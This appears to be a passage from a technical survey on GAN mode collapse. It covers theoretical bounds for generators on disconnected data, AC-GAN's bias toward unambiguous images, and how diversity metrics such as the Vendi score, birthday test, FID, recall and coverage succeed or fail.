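Most GANs draw z from a bell curve, so the position of the crossing also matters. With L = 20, the crossing is 0.2 long. If it sits in the middle of the curve, 8% of samples fall in the gap and each cluster gets 46%. If it sits between z = 2 and z = 2.2, where values of z are rare, only 0.9% fall in the gap, but one cluster gets 97.7% of the samples and the other gets 1.4%. A generator can therefore produce fewer unrealistic samples by neglecting a cluster, which is how Khayatkhoei and colleagues explain part of mode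 dropping. The neglected cluster is 36 times rarer than in the data, so a classifier's errors there are correspondingly harder to find by random sampling.

### Published bounds

Tanielian, Issenhuth and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Disconnected Manifolds*, proved a similar result for data of any dimension. Suppose the data form two equally common clusters a distance D apart, and the generator samples both equally. Let α be its precision, the share of generated samples that lie within the support of the real data. Then

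$$\alpha + \frac{D}{L\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\exp\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\Phi^{-1}(\alpha/2)\big]^2\right) \le 1$$

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching point on a standard bell curve. For D = 4 and L = 20, precision can be at most 92%, which agrees with the 8% in the example. Longer latent codes don't help. The proof uses a theorem about bell-shaped distributions in any number of dimensions, which states that a flat cut through the middle is the way to halve one with the least probability near the boundary.

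More clusters need more boundaries. Tanielian and colleagues showed that if a generator of fixed steepness keeps covering the same share of an ever-growing number of clusters, its precision falls towards zero. Issenhuth, Tanielian and colleagues (2022), in *Unveiling the Latent Space Geometry of Push-Forward Generative Models*, derived a bound for a finite number of clusters, m, that is at most one more than the number of values in the code. For a large enough L, a generator that samples all the clusters equally has

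$$\alpha \le 1 - e^{-3/2}\,\frac{D}{L}\sqrt{\log m}$$

where D is now the smallest distance between clusters. Going from ten clusters to a thousand increases this minimum loss by a factor of only 1.7. The best generator that Issenhuth and colleagues could construct has a weaker guarantee, with a loss that may grow as √(m log m), so the real cost of many clusters could be much higher. It divides the latent space into equal wedges that meet at the centre, and they found that better-performing GANs tend towards this arrangement.

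Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues (2022), in *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?*, asked how steep a generator must be to reproduce two clusters exactly when each is a bell curve, so that the gap between them is not quite empty. If the centres are m₁ and m₂, the standard deviation is σ and the first cluster holds a share λ of the data, then

$$L \ge \sigma \exp\!\left(\frac{\|m_2-m_1\|^2}{8\sigma^2} - \frac{\big[\Phi^{-1}(\lambda)\big]^2}{2}\right)$$

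For equal clusters with σ = 1, this requires a slope of 7.4 when the centres are 4 apart, 90 when they are 6 apart, and about 5 × 10²¹ when they are 20 apart. The required slope is greatest when the clusters are equal and falls by a factor of 15 when one holds only 1% of the data. Salmona and colleagues also proved that, for two equal clusters with nothing between them, the total variation distance between the generator and the data is at least Φ(D/2L) − ½. With D = 4 and L = 20 this is 4%, about half the smallest distance a generator in the one-dimensional example can reach. They acknowledge that their bounds are not tight.

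Salmona and colleagues then trained a GAN on 50,000 numbers from two such bell curves with centres 20 apart. The GAN put few samples in the gap between the curves but missed parts of the data. Engineers often limit a generator's slope to keep training stable. When the researchers limited it to 1, the GAN concentrated on one cluster. When they aimed for slopes of 5, 15 and 25, it began to produce both clusters but also became more prone to mode collapse. A GAN therefore needs a steep generator to separate clusters, which makes it hard to train.

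A diffusion model trained on the same numbers reproduced both clusters. It applies its network many times, so many gentle steps can add up to a very steep map. Salmona and colleagues' diffusion model also separated the clusters in noisy copies of two images of digits, but it generated them in the wrong proportions.

*Ensembles of Generative Adversarial Networks for Disconnected Data* (2020) notes that the mismatch between a continuous generator and disconnected data doesn't depend on the learning algorithm. It proposes either cutting the latent space into separate pieces or training several GANs. Khayatkhoei and colleagues also used several generators, but found that using each one equally often causes new problems. If there are more generators than clusters, some must share a cluster. The training objective also pushes the generators apart, so they can miss parts of that cluster. They therefore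 had the model learn how often to use each generator. Giving a generator a class label as an extra input also helps because it can then jump between classes, but Tanielian and colleagues point out that a varied class can still contain several clusters.

### Whether real images form separate clusters

All of this matters only if real images form separate clusters. Issenhuth and colleagues tested whether they do by dividing three image datasets into clusters with K-means and training a linear classifier to tell the clusters apart, which it did with 93% to 98% accuracy. This is weak evidence, because K-means always divides data along flat boundaries, so a linear classifier should do well even if the data form a single continuous cloud. Salmona and colleagues consider the question open. They suggest that GANs may do well on photographs of faces because faces don't form well-separated clusters.

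Better evidence comes from Tanielian and colleagues, who ranked generated images by how steep the generator is at each code. For handwritten digits, the steepest codes produced shapes that resembled both a 0 and a 6, and for clothing they produced shoes with unrealistic shapes. Discarding the steepest fifth of the digits raised precision from 91.2% to 93.3% but lowered recall from 93.7% to 91.8%. These ambiguous images are of little use to an attacker because people would not agree on what they show.

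A GAN trained on data that forms separate clusters doesn't necessarily miss whole classes. Issenhuth and colleagues found that each digit made up between 9.2% and 10.9% of a GAN's output on MNIST, and each class between 8.3% and 11.9% on CIFAR-10. So on these two datasets, the generators did not reduce the number of in-between images by dropping whole classes, though they may still have dropped rare kinds of image within a class.

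### Distant codes with nearly the same output

A limit on the generator's steepness restricts how far apart the images from two nearby codes can be, but two distant codes can still give the same image. In the one-dimensional example, a generator that is flat on either side of the crossing is ideal because each cluster is a single point. If the clusters had any width, the same generator would produce only one point from each, which is intra-mode collapse.

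In their 2026 study of pairing regularisation, Lin and colleagues isolated this problem by training small GANs on points spread evenly around a ring. A ring has no gaps, and a continuous generator can reproduce it exactly without being steep, for instance by turning one number in the code into an angle. Any lack of variety must therefore have another cause. The study measured recall (whether the generator can reach the real points) and coverage (how many real points have a generated point close by).

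| Training method | Precision | Recall | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GAN | 0.981 | 0.754 | 0.336 |
| With gradient penalty | 0.907 | 0.948 | 0.372 |
| With pairing loss | 0.970 | 0.962 | 0.851 |
| With both | 0.975 | 0.944 | 0.841 |

With the gradient penalty, the generator could reach almost the whole ring, but its samples bunched on narrow arcs, and about 63% of the real points had no generated point nearby. A tester who looked only at recall would wrongly conclude that the generator had almost the full variety of the data.

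The pairing loss tests whether one can tell which code produced which image. For a batch of B codes z₁, …, z_B, an extra network calculates a score ℓᵢⱼ for how well the image from code i matches code j. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} -\log\frac{\exp(\ell_{ii})}{\sum_{j=1}^{B}\exp(\ell_{ij})}$$

If every code gives the same image, the network can only guess the code, and the loss can't fall below log B. The loss approaches zero when each image clearly belongs to its own code. Training adjusts both the extra network and the generator to lower this loss, so it directly trains the generator to make distinguishable images. The differences don't have to be large, however. In principle, a faint pattern that identifies the code would be enough, even if people saw the same 7 every time.

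The pairing loss also does little to recover missing clusters. On data with several separate clusters, it raised recall from 0.184 to 0.494 but left one cluster uncovered. Adding the gradient penalty brought recall to 0.957 and coverage to 0.861. On a harder grid of 25 clusters, coverage was only 0.432 with both and 0.314 with the gradient penalty alone.

R3GAN's loss compares generated images with real ones and has no term that refers to the latent code. When Lin and colleagues trained R3GAN on their synthetic data, its samples still bunched together, which is consistent with a loss of this kind. They show the bunching only in plots, without scores, so it is unclear how severe it was.

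An older method, the mode-seeking loss, rewards the generator for keeping images apart. In the form that Li, Mo and colleagues give in *Improving Generative Adversarial Networks via Adversarial Learning in Latent Space*, it compares the images from two random codes with the same condition c, such as a class label:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ms}} = \frac{d_I\big(G(c,z_1),\,G(c,z_2)\big)}{d_z(z_1,z_2)}$$

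Here d_I is the distance between the images and d_z the distance between the codes. The ratio is the generator's average slope between the two codes, and the generator is trained to increase it. Li and colleagues made the loss more efficient by searching for pairs of codes that are far apart but give similar images, instead of using random pairs.

A few large differences can raise the average in the mode-seeking loss while many codes still give the same image. The loss also rewards distance between images even when this moves them away from the data. In Lin and colleagues' test on the grid, a GAN with this loss and a gradient penalty had a recall of 0.94 and a coverage of 0.255, but its precision was only 0.354, compared with a precision of 0.634 for the penalty alone. Lin and colleagues developed a competing method and may not have found the best settings for the mode-seeking loss.

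On photographs, the benefit of pairing depended on how the GAN was trained. Lin and colleagues added the pairing loss to StyleGAN2 on CIFAR-10. Without data augmentation, which shows the discriminator altered versions of the images, it raised coverage from 0.637 to 0.731 while recall stayed at about 0.42. With augmentation and about three times as much training, coverage was 0.780 without the pairing loss and 0.784 with it. The loss therefore added almost nothing in that setting, although Lin and colleagues argue that augmentation only hides the collapse.

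The generator's design also affects variety. StyleGAN generators use a small network to turn the latent code into a "style" code, then build the image from that. *One Pass Is Not Enough* replaces the small network with one that refines the style code over several rounds. On photographs of animal faces, this raised recall from 0.507 to 0.565 and slightly improved image quality, with the rest of the generator and the training schedule unchanged. The discriminator's design was also the same in both runs, so better feedback from the discriminator is not the obvious explanation for the gain. On CIFAR-10, the paper still reports a recall of only 0.467 for StyleGAN-XL, a later GAN in the same family, compared with 0.618 for EDM, a leading diffusion model.

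### The truncation trick

People sometimes reduce variety on purpose after training. The truncation trick, which Brock and colleagues used with BigGAN, a large GAN for ImageNet photographs, draws latent codes from a narrower distribution than the one used in training. The user sets a threshold and redraws any number in the code whose absolute value exceeds it. The images become more realistic but more alike. With a threshold of 1, the standard deviation of each number falls from 1 to 0.54. For a code of 128 numbers, fewer than one in 10²¹ of the codes drawn in training would meet this threshold, since all 128 numbers have to fall within it.

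Truncation doesn't work for every generator. Tanielian and colleagues quote Brock and colleagues as finding that only 16% of models tolerated it, compared with 60% of those trained with an extra penalty on the generator's weights. Truncation also suits some kinds of data better than others. In the earlier example of two clusters on a line, with L = 20 and the crossing in the middle of the bell curve, keeping only codes between −1 and 1 removes samples from the clusters but none from the gap, so the share of samples in the gap rises from 8% to 12%.

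Discarding the steepest codes avoids this problem because it removes the crossing itself. When Tanielian and colleagues compared the two methods on BigGAN, discarding steep codes gave a better trade-off between precision and recall for varied classes such as bubbles and house finches, while truncation worked particularly well for simpler ones such as parachutes. These results are what we would expect if the varied classes contain several clusters, but the researchers showed results for only three classes.

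Truncation can be undone, unlike mode collapse, because it doesn't change the generator. A tester who wants unusual images can sample from the full distribution again, though more of the images will be unrealistic. Measuring an attack on truncated samples may underestimate how many different errors the generator can reveal.

### Rewarding images that are easy to classify

An addition to the training objective also reduces variety. An auxiliary-classifier GAN (AC-GAN), introduced in *Conditional Image Synthesis With Auxiliary Classifier GANs* (2016), gives the generator a class label along with the latent code, so that a user can request a particular class, such as the digit 7. Besides the discriminator's real-or-generated score, training uses a classifier that predicts each image's label, and the generator is rewarded when the classifier recovers the label given to the generator. For ImageNet's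 thousand classes, the paper used 100 separate AC-GANs with ten classes each.

This reward favours unambiguous images. Let Q be the distribution of generated images x and their labels y, and let C(y|x) be the probability that the classifier gives to label y. Gong, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Twin Auxiliary Classifiers GAN*, split the generator's classification loss into two parts:

$$-\mathbb{E}_{Q}[\log C(y|x)] = \mathrm{KL}\big(Q_{Y|X}\,\|\,C_{Y|X}\big) + H_Q(Y|X)$$

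The first part of the sum is zero when the generator's labels match the classifier's probabilities. The second part is the conditional entropy, which measures how uncertain the label of a generated image is. It is zero only when each image always comes with the same label. Minimising the sum therefore makes the labels of generated images less ambiguous, even where the real data are ambiguous.

Suppose a certain scrawl is a 1 in 70% of cases and a 7 in 30%, and the classifier has learned these probabilities. A generator that produces the scrawl under both labels in the right proportions has an average classification loss of 0.61 on that image. If it produces the scrawl only when asked for a 1, the loss is 0.36. If it avoids the scrawl and draws an unmistakable 1, the loss is close to zero. Gong and colleagues proved that even if the generated images as a whole match the data perfectly, the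 classification loss is lowest when each image appears only under its most likely label. This reduces the variety of images in each class wherever classes overlap.

Shu, Bui and Ermon had already demonstrated the effect in *AC-GAN Learns a Biased Distribution*, using two artificial classes. Class A contained 0s and 1s, and class B contained 0s and 2s, so a 0 could belong to either class. The generator made fewer 0s as the weight on the classification loss increased, and almost none at high weights, although 0s were half the data. Gong and colleagues repeated the experiment and found the same trend. The bias also appeared on ordinary MNIST, where AC-GAN favoured plain 1s over 1s with serifs, which look more like 2s.

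Shu and colleagues report an Inception Score of 9.94 for AC-GAN and 9.80 for the real digits. The score rewards images that a classifier labels confidently, as long as all classes appear, so a generator can score higher than the real data by leaving out difficult digits.

Hou, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional GANs with Auxiliary Discriminative Classifier*, found a further fault. If P is the real distribution and the classifier is optimal for it, the generator's classification loss equals

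$$\mathrm{KL}(Q_{X,Y}\,\|\,P_{X,Y}) - \mathrm{KL}(Q_X\,\|\,P_X) + H_Q(Y|X)$$

The first term pulls the generated images and labels towards the real ones. The second has a minus sign, so it pushes the images as a whole away from the data, against the discriminator's influence. The third is the entropy term again. *Improved Input Reprogramming for GAN Conditioning* (2022) also gives two examples in which a version of AC-GAN provably learns a biased distribution. Several independent derivations, as well as experiments, therefore support the existence of this bias.

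Gong and colleagues add a second classifier, trained only on generated images, which the generator tries to confuse. This cancels the entropy term but, as Hou and colleagues point out, leaves the term with the minus sign. Hou and colleagues instead train one classifier to tell real cats from generated cats as well as cats from dogs, which in theory leaves only the first term.

Gong and colleagues measured the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. FID compares overall statistics of generated and real images, and a lower value means a closer match. AC-GAN had an FID of 82.5, and their own method had 7.2. Adding PacGAN's packing to AC-GAN lowered its FID to 20.9, so better feedback from the discriminator helped a lot but did not remove the bias. FID mixes realism with variety, but the lack of variety was also visible on a dataset of faces,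 where AC-GAN made very similar images of each person.

This bias is a particular problem for attacks on classifiers, because misclassified images are more likely near the boundaries between classes. A tester would want to try images such as a 1 with serifs that looks a little like a 2, but AC-GAN makes fewer of them than the data contain. Song and colleagues still used an AC-GAN for their search. The bias doesn't rule out such attacks, because the generator avoids the boundaries of its own classifier rather than the target's, and the target classifier may also make errors elsewhere.

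## How missing variety is measured

Missing modes are easy to count on MNIST, because a classifier can identify the digit in each generated image. Photographs of faces or bedrooms have no standard list of modes, so researchers have to estimate the missing variety from samples. Some tests measure only how similar the generated images are to one another. These tests can detect repetition, but finding that a generator never produces a particular digit, such as 7, requires a comparison with real data.

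Almost every test starts by using a neural network, usually one trained on other images, to turn each image into a list of numbers called features. Distances between pixels would be misleading, because moving a picture sideways by one pixel can change many pixel values even though people see the same picture. Distances between features are closer to what people see, but the results depend on which network, called the feature extractor, is used.

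### Similarity between generated images

The simplest test averages the similarity of all pairs of generated images. Researchers still use it: *Don't Settle at the Mode!* (2026), a study of lost diversity in flow-matching models, reports the average distance between image features alongside other scores. But Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, showed that this average becomes less sensitive as variety grows. Let k(x, x′) be the similarity of two images, from 0 for completely different to 1 for identical. The average dissimilarity of n images is

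$$1 - \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i, x_j)$$

If the images form m equally common groups, with identical images within each group and no similarity between groups, the average dissimilarity is 1 − 1/m. This is 0.99 for a hundred groups and 0.999 for a thousand, so a generator that lost nine-tenths of its thousand groups would score only 0.009 lower.

The Vendi score avoids this problem. It puts all the similarities into an n × n matrix K and calculates the eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₙ of K/n. These are never negative and add up to one, so one can treat them as shares and calculate their entropy:

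$$\mathrm{VS} = \exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big)$$

In the example with m groups, the nonzero eigenvalues are the groups' shares of the images, and the score is m. Uneven groups lower the score. If 90% of the images are in one group and 10% in another, the score is 1.38, not 2. Ecologists use the same formula to calculate an effective number of species.

Average dissimilarity and the Vendi score can rank the same model very differently. When Friedman and Dieng compared models that generate molecules, one model was among the most diverse by average dissimilarity but the least diverse by the Vendi score. Its molecules differed a lot on average, but they included clusters of identical or nearly identical ones.

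Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested 21 measures of this kind. They built sets of 10,000 items in which one aspect of variety increased in five steps. This was the number of categories, how evenly the items were spread over them, or how different the categories were. They checked whether each measure put the five sets in the right order. Average pairwise distance did well on artificial data, but its correlation with the right order fell by about half on sentences from Wikipedia. On those sentences, the Vendi score had a correlation of 0.77, and the best measure, graph entropy, had 0.88. No measure responded to only one aspect of variety. The test used text, so the ranking may be different for images.

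The Vendi score can't distinguish mode dropping from intra-mode collapse either. Suppose a generator makes all ten digits equally often, each digit has a Vendi score of v, and images of different digits have zero similarity. The total score is 10v. It falls to 9v if the generator stops making 7s or if each digit's score drops by a tenth.

Diversity scores based on similarity between images depend heavily on the similarity function. In Friedman and Dieng's tests on StackedMNIST, two GANs that produced all 1,000 digit combinations scored 867 and 747, compared with 944 for the real data. They concluded that a GAN can capture every mode and still be less diverse than its data. However, their similarity function compared only the digits that a classifier read in each image. Two confidently classified images of the same digits counted as identical even if the handwriting differed, so the scores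 did not measure variety within a mode.

Sample size also limits the score, which can never exceed n for n images. *Do Vendi Scores Converge with Finite Samples?* (2024) found that scores computed with a Gaussian kernel, a common similarity function, did not converge at sample sizes practical for researchers, often below 10,000. Random noise also scores highly, since every noisy image differs from every other. Friedman and Dieng therefore recommend using the score with a measure of quality.

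### The birthday test

Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, estimated how many different images a GAN can make from how soon it repeats itself. The idea comes from the birthday paradox: a group of only 23 people is more likely than not to include two with the same birthday. If a generator could make only N images, all equally likely, the chance of at least one repeat among s samples would be about

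$$1 - \exp\!\left(-\frac{s^2}{2N}\right)$$

Setting this probability to one half gives N = s²/(2 log 2), or about 0.72s². A 50% chance of a repeat among 400 images therefore implies about 115,000 equally likely images.

A GAN's output varies continuously, so exact repeats almost never occur, and Arora and Zhang looked for near-duplicates. They drew a batch of images, had a program pick out the 20 most similar pairs, and judged by eye whether any of them were near-duplicates. *Theoretical Limitations of Encoder-Decoder GAN architectures* (2017) notes that the visual check rules out false positives. The program can still miss duplicates, in which case the generator has less variety than the test suggests.

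Arora and Zhang first tested GANs trained on CelebA, a set of more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities. For a DCGAN, batches of about 400 images contained a duplicate at least half the time, which implies about 115,000 equally likely images. Batches of 640 contained one 90% of the time, which implies about 89,000, reasonably close to the first estimate. Arora and Zhang used a rougher estimate, the square of the batch size s, which gives 160,000 for batches of 400. This is still smaller than the training set. ALI, a GAN with an extra network that maps images back to codes, needed batches of 1,000 to produce duplicates about half the time, which implies about 720,000 images. The duplicated faces did not closely match any training photograph, so the GANs had not simply memorised their data.

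A Stacked GAN, then the best generator for CIFAR-10, was tested separately on each class. For aeroplanes, birds, deer and ships, a sample of about 500 images had an even chance of containing a duplicate, which implies about 180,000 different images per class. For cars and frogs, a sample of only 50 had the same chance. This implies about 1,800 different images per class, fewer than the 6,000 real ones. A single figure for the whole generator would not have shown this difference.

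Arora and Zhang also trained DCGANs with discriminators of eight sizes. The estimated number of distinct images each GAN could produce grew almost in proportion to the discriminator's size before levelling off. This trend is consistent with the theory that a small discriminator can't detect when a generator produces only a small number of distinct images, though these GANs produced far fewer than the theory's formula gives.

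*Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2018), a survey, points out that the calculation assumes all images are equally likely. Suppose a generator makes one image 10% of the time and never repeats any other. Then 20 samples have a 61% chance of containing a duplicate, even though the support is enormous. Arora and Zhang accept this because such a generator is faulty anyway. The test measures how concentrated the output is, which makes it suitable for detecting intra-mode collapse.

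The birthday paradox test is almost useless for detecting a missing mode. If a generator that can produce 115,000 equally likely images of digits stops producing 7s, the batch needed for an even chance of a duplicate shrinks only from 400 images to about 380. The test also requires sharp images. When Arora and Zhang tried it on a variational autoencoder, an older kind of generative model, the faces were too blurry to identify duplicates. In the test on images of bedrooms, the most similar pairs were mostly corrupted images with the same noise pattern, which appeared in 43 of 900 samples.

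### Why Inception Score and FID cannot isolate diversity

The Inception Score relies on Inception-V3, a classifier trained on ImageNet's thousand classes. Let p(y|x) be the probability that the classifier gives to class y for image x, and p(y) the average of this probability over all generated images. The score is

$$\mathrm{IS} = \exp\!\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y|x)\,\|\,p(y)\big)\Big)$$

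The score rewards only confident labels spread over many classes, so it doesn't detect intra-mode collapse. A generator that repeats one perfect picture per class gets the maximum score. The score also doesn't distinguish missing classes from poor images. With a ten-class classifier, the maximum is 10, and a score of 9 could mean that one class is missing or that all ten are present but some images are ambiguous.

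FID does use real data. It summarises the features of the real images by their mean μᵣ and covariance matrix Σᵣ, does the same for the generated images, and calculates

$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

For a single feature, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) is the squared difference between the means of the real and generated data plus the squared difference between their standard deviations. Suppose the real data has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A generator with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5 then gets an FID of 0.25, and so does one with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1, although the second has lost no variety.

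FID can miss the loss of half the modes. Suppose the real data form eight equal clusters evenly spaced around a circle, and a generator produces only every second cluster. Those four clusters have the same mean and covariance as all eight, so an FID calculated directly on the points is zero.

Generators of photographs can also have a good FID despite missing variety. *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues, 2019) found almost equal FIDs for two versions of StyleGAN, one that made good faces with limited variety and another that made varied faces, nearly all of poor quality. The paper also found that BigGAN had quite a good FID for lemons and broccoli but missed much of their variety. Real pictures of lemons don't vary much, so losing most of the variation changes FID only a little. Some researchers still read a low FID as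 a sign of diversity, as *Don't Settle at the Mode!* does for faces.

### Recall and coverage

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues proposed measuring fidelity and diversity separately. They estimate the support of the generated distribution by drawing a ball around each generated image in feature space, just large enough to reach its k-th nearest generated neighbour. Let r₁, …, r_N be the features of the real images and g₁, …, g_M those of the generated ones, and let ρ(·) be the distance from an image to its k-th nearest neighbour in its own set. Recall is the share of real images that fall inside at least one ball:

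$$\text{recall} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\,\|r_i - g_j\| \le \rho(g_j)\ \text{for some } j\,\big]$$

The symbol **1**[…] equals 1 when the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Precision swaps the two sets and measures fidelity. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues recommend k = 3 and 50,000 images in each set.

The balls around isolated generated images can be very large. *Toward a Generalization Metric for Deep Generative Models* (2020) gives the extreme example of a "generator" that produces only two images, copies of the two training images that lie furthest apart. Each is the other's nearest neighbour, so with k = 1 both balls have a radius equal to the largest distance in the data. All the training images lie inside them, so recall is perfect. In practice, a few badly distorted images can have a similar effect. In *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative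 Models*, Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020) added unusual, often distorted StyleGAN images to a sample of more normal ones. Recall rose by more than 11% for faces and 15% for bedrooms.

Naeem and colleagues proposed coverage, which draws the balls around the real images instead:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\,\|r_i - g_j\| \le \rho(r_i)\ \text{for some } j\,\big]$$

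A distorted image far from the data now has little effect, because it can't enlarge any ball. In the same test with unusual images, coverage rose by less than 2%. For a perfect generator and large samples of equal size, coverage is 1 − 1/2ᵏ whatever the data, or 0.97 for k = 5. Recall has no such formula, and it was only 0.67 when Naeem and colleagues compared two samples from the same 64-dimensional normal distribution.

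Recall and coverage also respond differently when a mode becomes rare. Naeem and colleagues took real MNIST digits as the "generated" set and gradually replaced the other digits with 0s. Recall barely changed until more than 90% of the set were 0s, while coverage fell steadily. Recall probably stayed high because the few remaining images of a digit such as 7 lie further apart, so their balls grow and still contain most of the real 7s. High recall is a valid estimate of support here, since the set still contains 7s, but it doesn't measure how often they occur. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) reasonably treats a large drop in recall as a strong sign of mode collapse, but the absence of a drop is only weak evidence against it.

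Coverage reflects frequency only weakly. Suppose a mode gets a share r of the generated images it should have. Going outwards from a real image in that mode, each successive neighbour is real with probability 1/(1 + r). The real image is uncovered only if its k nearest neighbours are all real, so the expected coverage of the mode is

$$1 - \left(\frac{1}{1+r}\right)^{k}$$

With k = 5, a mode that appears at half its proper rate still has a coverage of 0.87, and a mode that appears at a tenth of its proper rate has a coverage of 0.38. One generated image can lie in the balls of many real images and cover all of them.

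*Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (Salvy, Talbot and Thirion, 2025) introduces "clipped coverage", a version of the coverage score that is more sensitive to frequency. It counts the generated images in the ball around each real image and gives full credit only when there are at least k. Salvy et al. then rescale the result so that it falls linearly as bad images replace good ones. A score of 0.8 means that the generator covers the data as well as a set with 80% good images and 20% bad ones.

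### Matching real and generated images one to one

*CADMA* (2026) solves the same problem by letting each generated image count only once. Like coverage, it draws a ball around each real image, but it caps the radius at the average so that unusual real images don't get huge balls. It then pairs as many real images as possible with generated images, using each image at most once and requiring the generated image in each pair to lie in the real image's ball.

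The result is three scores. Take N real and N generated images. Let P be the number of pairs, C the number of real images with at least one generated image in their ball, and G the number of generated images that lie in at least one ball. Then

$$\text{matched coverage} = \frac{P}{N}, \qquad \text{dropping score} = \frac{C-P}{N}, \qquad \text{collapse score} = \frac{G-P}{N}$$

For example, suppose the real data form two clusters of three points each, and each real point's ball spans its whole cluster. The generator puts five points in the first cluster and one in the second. Every real point has a generated point in its ball, so ordinary coverage is 1. Matched coverage is only 4/6, because the first cluster allows three pairs and the second allows one. The dropping score is 2/6, for the two real points in the second cluster without a partner, and the collapse score is also 2/6, for the two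 surplus generated points in the first.

These names don't match the usual meanings of mode dropping and mode collapse. If the generator moves its last point from the second cluster to the first, the second cluster disappears from its output, yet the dropping score falls from 2/6 to 0 because it counts only real points that still have a generated point nearby. Ordinary coverage does reflect the loss, falling to 3/6, so one has to read the two scores together.

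The collapse score measures whether a region has too many generated images, not whether they are alike. In the example, a generator that put three identical points in each cluster would have perfect matched coverage and a collapse score of 0. With real images, each ball normally extends to the 70th nearest real neighbour, so the method can miss repetition within a ball.

To check the scores, the researchers built sets of samples for which they knew how much coverage should fall. In one test, the data formed seven equal clusters, and they gradually moved samples from six of them into the seventh, so the correct value fell linearly from 1 to 1/7. In another, they replaced the samples with outliers. They repeated both tests with real CIFAR-10 images. In the test that moved samples between classes, half of these images stood in for generated ones. The table shows the average distance between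 each score and the correct value, so lower is better.

| Score | Clusters, samples moved | Clusters, outliers added | CIFAR-10, samples moved | CIFAR-10, outliers added | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-recall | 0.230 | 0.260 | 0.368 | 0.560 | 0.355 |
| Recall | 0.206 | 0.214 | 0.252 | 0.179 | 0.213 |
| Coverage | 0.204 | 0.203 | 0.239 | 0.189 | 0.209 |
| Symmetric recall | 0.180 | 0.183 | 0.227 | 0.175 | 0.191 |
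| Probabilistic recall | 0.255 | 0.283 | 0.080 | 0.079 | 0.174 |
| TopR | 0.119 | 0.127 | 0.054 | 0.240 | 0.135 |
| Recall cover | 0.088 | 0.085 | 0.108 | 0.090 | 0.093 |
| Clipped coverage | 0.025 | 0.020 | 0.051 | 0.045 | 0.035 |
| Matched coverage | 0.019 | 0.023 | 0.039 | 0.025 | 0.027 |

Symmetric recall is the smaller of recall and coverage. Recall cover counts a ball only if it contains several samples. Probabilistic recall uses the probability that an image lies in a ball instead of a yes-or-no test. β-recall and TopR estimate the distribution's support in other ways.

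Recall's large errors are partly due to how the "correct" value is defined. As samples move between clusters, every cluster still contains some until the very end, so the support hardly changes and recall should stay high. But the "correct" value measures how far the frequencies overlap, which is 1 minus the total variation distance. Matched coverage is designed to estimate almost the same quantity. In the example with two clusters, the total variation distance is 1/3 and matched coverage is 2/3. Matched coverage has a small lead over clipped coverage, but this is not a strong reason to prefer it, since clipped coverage beats it in one of the four tests and loses none to recall or coverage. A better reason is that matched coverage has separate scores for dropping and collapse.

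### Failed sanity checks

*Position* (Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar, 2025) tested six fidelity scores and six diversity scores using simple checks with fixed pass criteria. The checks were based on failures reported in earlier papers and some new ones. Every score failed many checks. Fourteen of the checks tested whether a diversity score measures what it should. Probabilistic recall did best, passing seven, while recall and coverage passed five each.

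All twelve scores failed a check in which the real and generated data differ greatly in one feature and not at all in many others. The scores rely on straight-line distances, which combine the differences in every feature. If 1,000 features each vary with a standard deviation of 1, two random points are typically about 44.7 apart. A gap of 6 in one more feature raises this only to about 45.1. The scores could likewise miss a generator that never draws the crossbar on a 7 if only a few features depend on the crossbar.

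Another check used two cubes with sides of length 1 that share a fifth of their volume, with real data spread evenly over one and generated data over the other. Recall and coverage should both be about 0.2, but no score came close. In 64 dimensions, such cubes can be offset by only 0.025 along each dimension, a total distance of 0.2, while two random points in the same cube are typically about 3.3 apart. Almost every real point therefore has generated points as close as its real neighbours, although 80% of the real data lie outside the generated data's cube.

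All six diversity scores also failed when the generator replaced two separate clusters with one broad cloud. Räisä and colleagues call this mode collapse, though the cloud still covers both clusters. When the generated set gradually shifted towards one mode, recall failed, as it had for Naeem and colleagues, but coverage passed.

Räisä and colleagues conclude that these scores can't show whether a generator is good in absolute terms, and that even comparisons between generators need care. They accept that an imperfect score can still be useful and that their artificial data are simpler than real images, but they argue that a score that fails in simple cases is unlikely to work in complicated ones. For detecting missing modes, they recommend probabilistic recall, which did worse than ordinary recall on the artificial clusters in the table above. Most of their checks test whether a score moves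 in the right direction, while the table measures its distance from an exact value.

Salvy and colleagues designed clipped coverage partly in response to this critique and report that it performs well on the same checks. But clipped and matched coverage still use distances between features, so they too could miss a difference in one feature among a thousand.

### The choice of feature extractor

No score can detect a loss of variety that its feature extractor does not capture. In *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (2023), Stein, Cresswell and colleagues asked more than 1,000 people to tell real images from generated ones and collected 207,000 answers. On three of four datasets, images from diffusion models were the hardest to recognise as fake, yet FID often ranked GANs higher. One cause was FID's feature extractor, Inception-V3, which was trained to recognise ImageNet's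 classes. On photographs of people, the regions that most affected FID were usually not part of the face. Replacing Inception-V3 with DINOv2 brought the rankings into line with people's judgements.

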